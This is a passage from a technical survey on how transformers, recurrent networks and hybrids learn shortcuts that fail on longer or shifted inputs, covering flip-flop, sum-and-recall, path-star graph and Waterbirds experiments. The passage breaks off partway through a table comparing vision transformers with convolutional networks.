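This measure equals the number of tokens when attention is uniform, and 1 when a single token gets all the weight. In the first layer, it fell to about 1.8 when the query input came from a range nine times as wide as in training.

Flattening the attention did not restore accuracy. For lines with coefficients of up to ±10, the error was 30 at a temperature of 2 and 41 at a temperature that made attention almost uniform. On the training range, the same change in temperature raised the error from 0.0002 to 0.27. Networks trained from scratch with flatter attention, linear attention or several other replacements for softmax failed in broadly the same way.

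These results show that flattening attention is not enough, but its exact role is unclear. The researchers measured concentration while changing the query inputs, but tested flattening on a trained network while changing the coefficients, so the two experiments may involve different failures. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that a well-chosen temperature can help, using an analysis that replaces softmax with a close approximation. The benefit may depend on the task and on how the data change.

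### Recurrent memory with an undo instruction

The LSTM made no errors on flip-flop strings, but another recurrent model, the state-space model Mamba-2, made some. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) trained very small versions of Mamba-2 on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 51 to 100. A string counted as correct only if every read was right. On the standard task, a one-layer model scored 96.25% on the longer strings and a two-layer model scored 99.05%. This does not show that Mamba-2 is worse than the LSTM, because Liu and colleagues did not change the string length in their tests.

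Zhou also added an undo instruction, which cancels the latest write and restores the value before it. After the writes 1, 0 and 1, for instance, an undo restores 0. The network therefore has to remember earlier values as well as the current one. The two-layer model scored 98.55% on ordinary test strings and 87.35% on longer ones, while the one-layer model scored 95.95% and 79.10%.

A possible shortcut is to flip the current bit at every undo. This gives the right answer after the writes 1, 0 and 1, but not after 1 and 1, where an undo should leave the bit at 1. About 5% of the training instructions were undos, so long runs of them were rare. Zhou therefore tested the two-layer model on strings with 11 writes followed by 10 undos, which is within the training length. It was right 41.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

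Zhou concludes that the model had learned to flip the bit, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhou changed the cancelled bits in the strings the model had answered correctly, 38% of the answers changed, so the model was using information it should have discarded. But ten flips return the bit to its last written value. If the written bits are random, that value matches the correct answer half the time, so flipping alone would not explain a score below 50%.

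The result comes from one random seed, and researchers have not proved that Mamba-2 can represent the full solution. Zhou did not train a transformer on the undo task, so the experiment does not show whether attention would avoid the error.

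## Adding attention to a recurrent network

In the parity and flip-flop tests, the LSTM was perfect on unusual sequences that caused errors in transformers. A hybrid could in principle combine the LSTM's state tracking with attention's recall. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of adding attention to an LSTM. All five hybrids gained accurate recall but lost the LSTM's ability to add up longer sequences.

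### One sequence, two questions

Each sequence in their task is a list of keys and values followed by two questions. The first asks for the sum of all the values modulo 10, and the second asks for the value of one key. If the list is "c 4, a 7, f 5" and the second question is about "a", the answers are 6 and 7. A response counts as correct only if both answers are right. To compute the sum, the network needs only a running state with ten possible values, but to recall a value it needs the whole list, because it learns which key matters only at the end.

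The training sequences were up to 25 long, and the test sequences were up to 100 long. Phan and colleagues also trained every network on each question separately. The table gives the accuracies from these single-question experiments. Chance accuracy on the sum is 0.10.

| Network | Sum, length 25 | Sum, 30 | Sum, 50 | Recall, length 25 | Recall, 50 | Recall, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
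| Transformer | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, then attention | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Attention, then LSTM | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| LSTM and attention side by side | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Attention between two LSTMs | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hybrid block (both in one layer) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

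On sums, the LSTM alone still had an accuracy of 1.00 at length 100. The hybrids' accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.73 only five steps beyond the training length, even though each contained an LSTM that could have solved the task alone and the task required no lookup.

### Why the network learns a second solution

Training covers only sequences up to length 25, where the LSTM's update rule and a table of totals, like the table of counts for parity, both give the right answer. The table lacks entries for the larger totals that longer sequences can reach. If the values are random digits, the total at length 25 averages 112.5 and cannot exceed 225. At length 50 it averages 225, so about half of the totals are larger than any in training.

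Which solution the network learns can depend on which one lowers the loss first. Suppose the LSTM and attention run side by side and each adds to the score of the right answer. The usual classification loss pushes that score up with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. With ten equally likely answers, p starts at 0.1 and both parts receive a push of 0.9. If attention raises p to 0.99 first, the LSTM's push falls to 0.01. The XOR rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network stalled for the same reason. On longer sequences, the half-trained LSTM then cannot outweigh the wrong scores that attention adds.

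Ebrahimi and colleagues found that an LSTM learns sums from far fewer examples than a transformer, so we might expect the LSTM in a hybrid to learn the task before attention does when examples are scarce. Phan and colleagues generated 16,384 new sequences for every epoch, so a shortage of examples never limited attention. They did not examine the circuits inside the hybrids or track which part learned first. Their evidence for a shortcut is that the hybrids' sums were perfect or nearly perfect up to length 25 but fell to chance soon afterwards.

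### Training the recurrent part first

Their remedy, delayed attention training, changes only the order of learning:

1. Switch the attention modules off and train the LSTM for 1,500 epochs. It can learn the sum, but it recalls keys unreliably.
2. Switch attention on and train the whole network together, with a learning rate that drops to a tenth after 500 epochs.

When the second stage begins, errors in the sum should contribute little to the loss. Most of the remaining errors concern recall, so the gradient should mainly train attention for recall rather than for a second way of adding. The LSTM's weights stay trainable, however, so this stage could still overwrite its rule.

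Hybrids trained this way answered both questions correctly more than 90% of the time at three times the training length. Accuracy dropped at length 100, which Phan and colleagues attribute to attention spreading over more tokens. The single-question results fit this explanation, because at length 100 the LSTM still added perfectly while the hybrids' recall fell to between 0.76 and 0.92.

This short paper tests small networks on one synthetic task and does not report variation between random seeds. The two procedures differ in their learning-rate schedules as well as in the delay. The LSTM trained at the higher rate for 1,500 epochs before attention was added, whereas the jointly trained networks switched to the lower rate after 500. The researchers left out state-space models because they expected these models to behave like transformers on sums. The method also requires a recurrent part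 that can learn its share of the task on its own, which may be hard to arrange when nobody knows in advance how the task divides.

### The layer where attention enters

Joint training does not always ruin the recurrent solution. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a three-layer recurrent network on running sums modulo 5. Its layers store their state as angles, and each token adds an increment to them. Every layer also attends to the five previous tokens. In a single layer, they widened attention to 40 previous tokens and let it read either the layer's output, which includes the accumulated state, or only the proposed increments.

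Training used lengths up to 40, and testing used length 80, where chance is 20%. The first three rows are averages over seven seeds, and the last three rows are averages over three seeds.

| Layer with wide attention | What it reads | Accuracy at length 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.2% |
| Top | State | 74.8% |
| Top | Increments | 70.8% |
| None | – | 71.1% |
| Bottom | State | 19.4% |
| Bottom | Increments | 62.6% |

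Wide attention to the state in the bottom layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the top layer, it did not lower average accuracy, and it cut the standard deviation across seeds from 22.4 to 6.2 percentage points. A plausible reason is that the bottom layer's output determines what the layers above write into their own states, while no recurrent layer reads the top layer's output.

Goo and colleagues also switched off the attention to increments after training. In the top layer, this barely changed accuracy, from 70.8% to 70.6%. In the bottom layer, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 22.6%, so the network had come to depend on attention there to compute the sum itself.

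Placing attention last did not protect the LSTM in Phan and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that Goo and colleagues supplied the correct running sum at every token, which trains the update rule directly, whereas Phan and colleagues supplied only the final sum. Neither group tested whether this difference explains their conflicting results.

### Language models that neglect their recurrent layers

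A similar competition appears in much larger networks, where it harms long-range memory rather than arithmetic. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters that alternate recurrent layers with attention limited to a recent window. Widening the window from 128 to 2,048 tokens slightly improved prediction of ordinary code but made the models worse at finding a fact in a text much longer than the window. The researchers argue that wide attention solves most recall problems in training, so the recurrent layers are rarely trained to remember over long distances.

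The researchers then chose a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens at random for each training batch. The models trained with the short window half the time, and they did well on both short and long texts. The researchers also tested the method on models with 7 billion parameters.

*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in a popular method for converting a trained transformer into a hybrid that needs less compute. The hybrid uses ordinary attention for the latest 64 tokens and linear attention for everything before them. A Mistral-7B model converted this way averaged 65.5% on six benchmarks. It averaged 65.6% with linear attention switched off and 34.8% with only linear attention, about the same as with no attention at all (34.4%). Linear attention was therefore contributing nothing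 to the benchmark results, which could not be seen from the converted model's score alone.

The training objective was largely responsible. The conversion trains linear attention and the recent window so that their combined output matches the original model's, which the window can mostly achieve alone. When Benfeghoul and colleagues instead trained linear attention to match the full output by itself, its score without the window rose from 35.4% to 47.2%, before any further fine-tuning. One of their remedies is to switch off the window at random during training. Like random window sizes and delayed attention, this prevents the model from relying on the easier component for part of training, so the other component has to learn.

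### How each architecture finds a stored item

Similar recall scores can come from different mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3 because 3 followed the earlier C. Each test list had 32 pairs. To locate the mechanism, they replaced the earlier C with another symbol, which made the network fail. They then restored the original internal signal at one position after the first layer and checked whether the right answer came back.

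If restoring the signal at the value "3" recovers the right answer, the first layer had attached the key to its value, as in an induction head. If restoring it at the final "C" recovers the answer, the first layer had already completed the lookup. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest networks.

| Architecture | Original list | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
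|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based (linear attention with short convolutions) | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 85% |

Attention and Based use two steps in successive layers, while Mamba and DeltaNet do everything in a single layer. Mamba connects each key with its value using a short convolution that combines the last four tokens before the recurrent update. In most of the successful Mamba networks, the convolution carried the key to the position of the *next* key in the list, where its window covers the whole preceding pair. Mamba failed to learn the task when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution.

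Adjacent pairs suit a convolution because the value is always one step after its key. In a second task, the distance between related tokens varied. Mamba still learned this task without the convolution, but it switched to the two-layer method that attention uses. The mechanism therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

Storage is a separate constraint. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) analysed a prediction task in which the network needs one particular earlier input. In one version, one of R different keys identifies that input. Softmax attention can find it with representations whose size grows like log R, because the earlier tokens remain available and only have to be distinguishable. A state-space model has to keep the candidates distinct within its state, and they prove that the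 size of this state must grow almost in proportion to R. For 1,024 keys, the two sizes are about 10 and about 1,000, up to constant factors.

The advantage reverses in the other version, where position identifies the required input, which is always K steps back. A convolution of width K + 1 can fetch it, and a small recurrent state can accumulate what the network learns from the sequence. To achieve the same rate of error, attention needs a window that grows with the square root of the sequence length.

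Experiments with practical models agreed with the theorems. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the smallest transformer width that performed well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. With a fixed delay of 16 steps, the successful transformer that used the least memory still needed 5.2 times as much as the smallest successful Mamba-2. The lower bound for state-space models applies to designs in which only the first layer has input-dependent gates. The theorems also concern what a network can represent, which may differ from what it learns in training.

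A network with both recurrent and attention layers tends to learn to use attention for recall. Afendulev and colleagues found this by erasing either the recurrent memory or the attention memory, and Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, obtained the same result in three other hybrids with 2 to 51 billion parameters. When they switched off attention, accuracy at finding a fact in a long text fell to 0%, even if they gave the model the text twice. About 15% of the attention heads were enough for nearly perfect retrieval.

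The division persists even when a model has very little attention. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps the 20 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B most important for retrieval and replaces the other 492 with state-space heads. In this hybrid, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads.

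Adding recurrent layers can also improve or impair recall. In *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids learned to find a repeated sequence of tokens from less data than transformers and generalised better to new lengths, but they were worse at retrieving an item by its position. The paper attributes this weakness to the recurrent layers, which make the representations of neighbouring tokens similar and so harder to tell apart when the lookup must be precise.

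### Olmo Hybrid

The most closely matched large comparison does the opposite, putting recurrent layers into a transformer. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters in which three of every four layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. It replaces those layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. The hybrid has nearly the same size and training procedure as Olmo 3 and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

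The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. It reached the same prediction loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of the main training stage, it scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 against 19.6). After a second stage on selected data, it led in every main group of benchmarks.

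The hybrid also did better than Olmo 3 on RULER, a set of synthetic tests in which a model must find or combine information in long texts. Part of that gain comes from how the models handle positions. Olmo 3 uses YaRN, which rescales rotary positions for longer texts, while the released hybrid uses DroPE, which removes them late in training. The hybrid's recurrent layers still supply information about position.

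| Model | Position method | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The 14.1-point gap at 64,000 tokens shrinks to 6.0 points when both models use YaRN, so the other 8.1 points come from the change of position method. Merrill and colleagues give no RULER result for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so we cannot tell how much the transformer would have gained from the same change. The transformer was ahead at 4,000 tokens.

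None of these benchmarks measures reliance on shortcuts, because none contains a cue that matches the right answer throughout training and stops matching it afterwards. A model could learn faster and score higher on them but still fail the way Phan and colleagues' hybrids did.

Smaller experiments in the same paper come closer to answering that question. The networks read short programs that store a row of bits and five variables pointing to places in the row. The program repeatedly swaps variables, and the network must then output the bit that one of them points to. If the row is 0, 1, 0, 0 and the variable *a* points to place 1 (counting from 0), the answer is 1. If *a* first swaps with a variable that points to place 3, the answer becomes 0. Solving this task with many swaps and a long row requires both state tracking and recall.

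The paper proves that a hybrid can solve the task by switching layer type once, in either order. Recurrent layers can track the swaps before attention retrieves the bit, or attention can retrieve all five bits before recurrent layers swap them. A transformer alone cannot solve the task at every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, and a recurrent network alone runs out of memory as the row grows.

In training, the hybrid stayed essentially perfect at every difficulty tested, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network both got worse. Its attention was trained from the start, together with its other parts. The setting was more favourable than Phan and colleagues' in at least two ways. The training programs included checks that revealed the variables' intermediate values, so the network was trained directly on the update rule. An alternative to that rule was also harder to learn through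 attention, because orderings of five items are much more difficult for a transformer than sums. The experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences.

The hybrid also needed a recurrent layer that could represent swaps. Gated DeltaNet can do this only if its update can multiply part of the state by a negative number. Without this option, the hybrid's accuracy on the combined task fell to 57% with 128 swaps, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

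### Which large models are hybrids

By late 2026, some of the largest open models were hybrids, but many developers still used attention alone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on Kimi Delta Attention, which despite its name is a recurrent layer related to DeltaNet. In November the company released the weights of the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The table shows some of the large models that Raschka lists in *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

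| Model | Released in 2026 | Parameters | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |
| Successor to Ling 3.0 Flash | October | 560 billion | 63 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 320 billion | 34 | 11 |
| NVIDIA model based on Nemotron 3 Super | October | 120 billion | 40 | 8 |
| Mistral's largest listed model | October | 1 trillion | 0 | 72 |
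| Tencent Hy4 | November | 770 billion | 0 | 78 |
| GLM-5.4 | November | About 750 billion | 0 | 78 |

GLM appears in both groups, so a developer may use a hybrid for one model and attention alone for another. MiniMax went back from linear to full attention with its M2 model, as jianyuh noted in *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025), and a later model from October 2026 uses sparse attention in all 60 layers.

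In an earlier count, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 21 of the 101 models classified combined attention with DeltaNet-style, Mamba or similar recurrent layers. This gives a rough idea of the overall share, since the count includes older models and several versions of the same model, and omits closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

Saving memory is a practical reason to adopt these designs. Merrill and colleagues calculate that a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 megabyte however long the text is, while a common type of attention layer stores 128 megabytes at 32,000 tokens. The recurrent layers can save memory without tracking state well. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 all use DeltaNet-style layers without the negative multipliers that were needed for the swapping task.

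## Finding a path when the training text gives away the next step

Phan and colleagues' hybrids learned an easy solution that left too little training signal to learn a better one. A training objective can cause the same problem. Language models usually learn to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task in which those correct tokens make most of the answer easy to predict, so the model fails to learn the one hard step. Transformers fail in this way, and so does Mamba, which has no attention.

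### Teacher forcing

This way of training is known as teacher forcing. For a question q with the correct answer r₁, r₂, …, r_L, training minimises

−Σ log p(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

The earlier tokens in each term come from the correct answer, whatever the model would have written. When the model answers a new question, it must continue from its own tokens instead.

A common criticism of generating text one token at a time is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time completes 200 tokens without an error only 13% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a different failure, which develops during training and affects the start of the answer.

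### A graph with one hard choice

In their task, several branches of equal length leave one start node and never meet. Suppose three branches leave node M:

- M → C → T → K
- M → R → A → F
- M → H → D → P

The model receives the connections in random order, such as "T K, M R, A F, M C", followed by the start node M and the goal F. It has to write the path M, R, A, F.

| Node to predict | Correct nodes the model sees | What it has to do |
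|---|---|---|
| R | M | Find out which of C, R and H leads to F |
| A | M, R | Find the connection that starts with R |
| F | M, R, A | Find the connection that starts with A |

An induction head can predict A and F by following the connections, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

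Only R depends on the goal, and the simplest way to find it is to work backwards from F. The only connection into F comes from A, and the only connection into A comes from R. If the model had to predict the whole path from the question alone, A would be a useful intermediate target because it is only one backward step from F. With teacher forcing, the model is given R and can follow the connection from R to A, so predicting A no longer helps it learn the backward search.

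That leaves R as the only target that can teach the search, and a partly correct search does not help predict it. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of four backward steps, it would have 10,000 combinations to try, and only the fully correct one would beat guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that learning could take time exponential in the path length, but this depends on their assumptions. A model that already tended to repeat one operation at every step would have only ten combinations to try.

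### Accuracy with the answer shown, hidden or reversed

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a small Mamba on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with random node labels. They also tested two changes to the training:

- **Hidden answer:** they replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with copies of a meaningless token, but kept the same targets.
- **Reversed answer:** the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start, so every step was a simple lookup.

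The table shows how often each model wrote the whole path correctly on new graphs of the same shape. Branch lengths include the start node.

| Training | Model | 2 branches of 5 | 2 branches of 20 | 5 branches of 5 | 10 branches of 5 | 20 branches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guess a branch) | – | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Teacher forcing | Small transformer | 49.8% | 49.1% | 19.1% | 8.1% | 0% |
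| Teacher forcing | GPT-2 Large | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Teacher forcing | Mamba | 48.5% | 48.7% | 20.2% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Hidden answer | Small transformer | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden answer | GPT-2 Large | 99.9% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Hidden answer | Mamba | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed answer | Small transformer | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Reversed answer | GPT-2 Large | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
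| Reversed answer | Mamba | 98.5% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 0% |

No model trained with ordinary teacher forcing did better than picking a branch at random. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed its branch to the end in at least 95% of cases, except on graphs with 20 branches, where they had trouble fitting even the training data.

Hiding the answer let GPT-2 Large solve several graphs. On graphs with five branches of five nodes, it learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. But hiding the answer also removes the easy targets, and in most of the failed cases the models could not fit their training data. Hiding the answer never helped Mamba, so the only evidence that Mamba could learn the task in another format comes from the reversed answers.

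Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. Its accuracy stayed at chance, so the easy later nodes do not directly interfere with learning the hard first one. The later nodes matter because they stop providing the intermediate targets the model needs to learn the first node.

### Why an ordinary test detects this failure

Most of the shortcuts in earlier sections work on any test drawn from the training distribution. This one fails even on new graphs of the same kind, because it relies on the correct earlier nodes, which are available in training but not when the model writes its own answer. Training on more of these graphs would not remove the shortcut, because the correct nodes make the later steps easy in every one.

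Following the connections also fits the definition of a shortcut only loosely, because it is a correct way to continue once the first node is right. The harm comes from what the model fails to learn because this rule is available.

A model's score still depends on the choice of measure. On graphs with two branches of five nodes each, a model that guesses the first step and gets every later step right would predict 90% of the nodes correctly when given the correct earlier nodes. On its own, it would complete only 50% of the paths correctly.

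### Planning or tracing a branch

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that teacher forcing could cause similar failures wherever a writer must plan a later part, such as a plot twist, before writing what leads up to it. They did not test this on stories or on very large models. The main objection is that their result may depend on details of the task that have little to do with planning.

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and then changed the input. When each branch's connections stayed together and the question came before the graph, a small transformer learned the task in all 11 runs at every size tested. But that layout allows a new shortcut, because the first node is always a fixed distance before the goal in the list. With the connections fully shuffled, a larger transformer that could also attend to later tokens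 succeeded in 43 of 44 runs. It was trained with random parts of the answer hidden and with different goals for the same graph.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several ways to make the task learnable for ordinary transformers that cannot attend to later tokens. Most of them keep teacher forcing:

- Hide or replace some of the earlier answer nodes at random.
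- Ask for paths to nodes partway along a branch, as well as to its end.
- Mix graphs with branches of different lengths.
- Train on certain branching trees, then test on the original graphs.

All of these give the model shorter versions of the same search. For example, finding a path to a node two steps away requires only one backward step. In most of them, the model can still predict many nodes by following connections, so there is no need to prevent this if the training data include easier searches.

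Frydenlund also found evidence that choosing a branch is not the hard part. In one experiment, the model first had to write down the two ends of every branch, in sorted order. It learned to list and sort the nodes at one end but usually could not match them with the nodes at the other, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching the ends requires following each branch, but not choosing between them. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing the graph from shuffled connections, but doubts that the result applies to more complex tasks.

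This weakens the claim that next-token prediction cannot teach planning, but it supports the narrower point that the model lacks useful intermediate targets. All of Frydenlund's methods became less reliable as the graphs grew, and the experiments covered at most five branches of up to 15 nodes. They also used fresh graphs throughout training. When Frydenlund asked for paths to intermediate nodes using a fixed dataset, which is closer to the original setting, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

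Storing the graph in the weights instead of the input has a much larger effect. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers and Mamba to memorise all the connections in one large graph. For 75% of the branches, they also trained the models to give the first step towards the end of the branch, without showing the rest of the path. On the remaining branches, the models found the first step with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

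This is possible because training gave nodes from the same branch similar embeddings, so a model could choose the first node whose embedding best matched the goal's, without tracing the branch step by step. The models failed when their embeddings were frozen. The first node is therefore not always hard to learn on its own, but this solution works only for a graph the model has memorised.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal signals could predict later tokens in its written reasoning. For the next two steps, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time, but prediction worked further ahead only in tasks with a regular structure, such as parity. A model that writes out its reasoning may not need a full plan at the start, so a short planning range alone does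 not show that teacher forcing has caused a failure.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a milder change than hiding the whole answer. The model is still given the correct earlier tokens, but extra output layers also predict tokens further ahead. In the example above, it has to predict A when given only M, so it cannot read A off from R. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on graphs with two branches of five nodes, training to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training graphs, while ordinary training stayed at 50% with every amount of data tested.

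To explain the difference, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on smaller graphs. In one example, the branches are 3 → 7 → 2 and 3 → 6 → 0. The input ends with the goal 0 and the start 3, and the next node should be 6. The trained network finds it in two steps:

1. In the first layer, tokens attend to the token before them. The final 3 picks up the goal, 0, and the 0 in the connection "6 0" picks up 6.
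2. In the second layer, the final position uses the goal to find the 0 in that connection, and copies the 6 stored there.

This resembles an induction head, except that it copies the token before the match.

The extra prediction helps because its target is the goal, which is always just before the last input token. In the simplified network, the extra output reads directly from the first layer and so trains it to attend to the previous token. With ordinary training, the signal first passes through the untrained second layer, which averages over all positions. The correct next node is never just before the last token, so the gradient moves attention away from that position.

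The proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that the output layers are fixed in advance. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to handle branches this short, so the simplified network may make the failure more likely. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on five branches of five nodes each.

They also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary training improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. They conclude that it helps in ways beyond removing the easy rule. The trees also contain shorter searches near the goal, which Frydenlund found helpful, so this comparison changes two things at once.

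The benefit varied across other tasks. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false conditions must all hold. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that two-token prediction with further changes to the network raised accuracy on a block-stacking task from 77.9% to 85.7%. A simpler two-token version reached 79.3%.

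Multi-token prediction does not always solve the original task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that it failed on graphs with five branches of five nodes, even with four output layers. Training the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy on the same graphs. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model that learns to predict its own next internal state reached nearly 100% accuracy on every graph shape tested. Changing the training text can also help. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), the training text gave a later part of the path early, and the trained models could solve graphs with two branches of ten nodes when they wrote their own intermediate goals.

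### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

Reinforcement learning avoids teacher forcing because the model writes its own answer and receives a reward if the answer is correct. The model can also write out its reasoning first, which lets it search the branches one at a time. But it can learn only if some of its attempts succeed.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, in this way. Their basic method makes five attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the average. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, the model started with a success rate of about 20%, so 67% of these groups of five should include at least one success. The model learned this task with the basic method and with each of three more elaborate ones.

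The model never succeeded at first on ten branches of ten nodes, so every reward was zero and the basic method had nothing to learn from. The other three methods also failed, even though they were meant to encourage varied attempts or reward good intermediate steps.

Adding easier graphs to the training data solved the problem without changing the basic method, but only if they required the right kind of search:

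| Graphs mixed with ten branches of ten | Result on ten branches of ten |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five | Learned |
| Two branches of five | Not learned; the model often searched only two branches |
| Five branches of two | Not learned; the model solved the easy graphs with a simple lookup |
| All three easier kinds | Learned |

As in Frydenlund's experiments, smaller versions of the search helped the model learn the larger one. But the obstacle was different, because these models received no reward at all, whereas a model that guesses a branch would sometimes be right.

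A larger language model can do worse than guessing. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct on graphs with 25 branches. Before any reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each. Choosing a branch at random and following it correctly would solve about 48% of them in the same number of attempts. The paper attributes the result to habits from earlier training that made the model favour a wrong branch.

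## Misleading cues in images and written instructions

Most of the experiments so far trained small networks from scratch on artificial sequences. Models used in practice are usually pretrained on a large general dataset, and they handle photographs and text that contain many cues at once. Natural training data also tend to include some exceptions to a misleading cue, which give a model a little evidence against it. For image classifiers, the amount of pretraining matters more than the choice between attention and convolution.

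### Patches as tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 384 × 384 pixel image with 16 × 16 patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. The network turns each patch into an embedding, adds a position vector, and places an extra class token at the start. Attention layers then move information between the patches, and the network predicts the label from the final embedding of the class token.

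In a vision transformer, any patch can attend to any other from the first layer, while a convolutional network at first combines only neighbouring pixels. This long-range attention could make shortcuts easier to learn, because a patch on a bird's wing can take in information from a distant patch of water as easily as from the beak.

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for testing this. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, mostly matching the background to the type of bird. The training set contains 4,795 pictures:

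| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The model is meant to look at the bird, but it can use the background as a shortcut. This shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of the training pictures and the wrong answer for the other 240. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four groups. A model that used only the background would score 95% on pictures with the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

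### Transformers against convolutional networks

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared vision transformers (ViT) with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of convolutional networks. All the networks in their main comparison were pretrained on the same 12.8 million images of ImageNet-21k. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned each network on Waterbirds and averaged the results over three runs.

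| Network | Parameters | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 96.8% | 89.3% |
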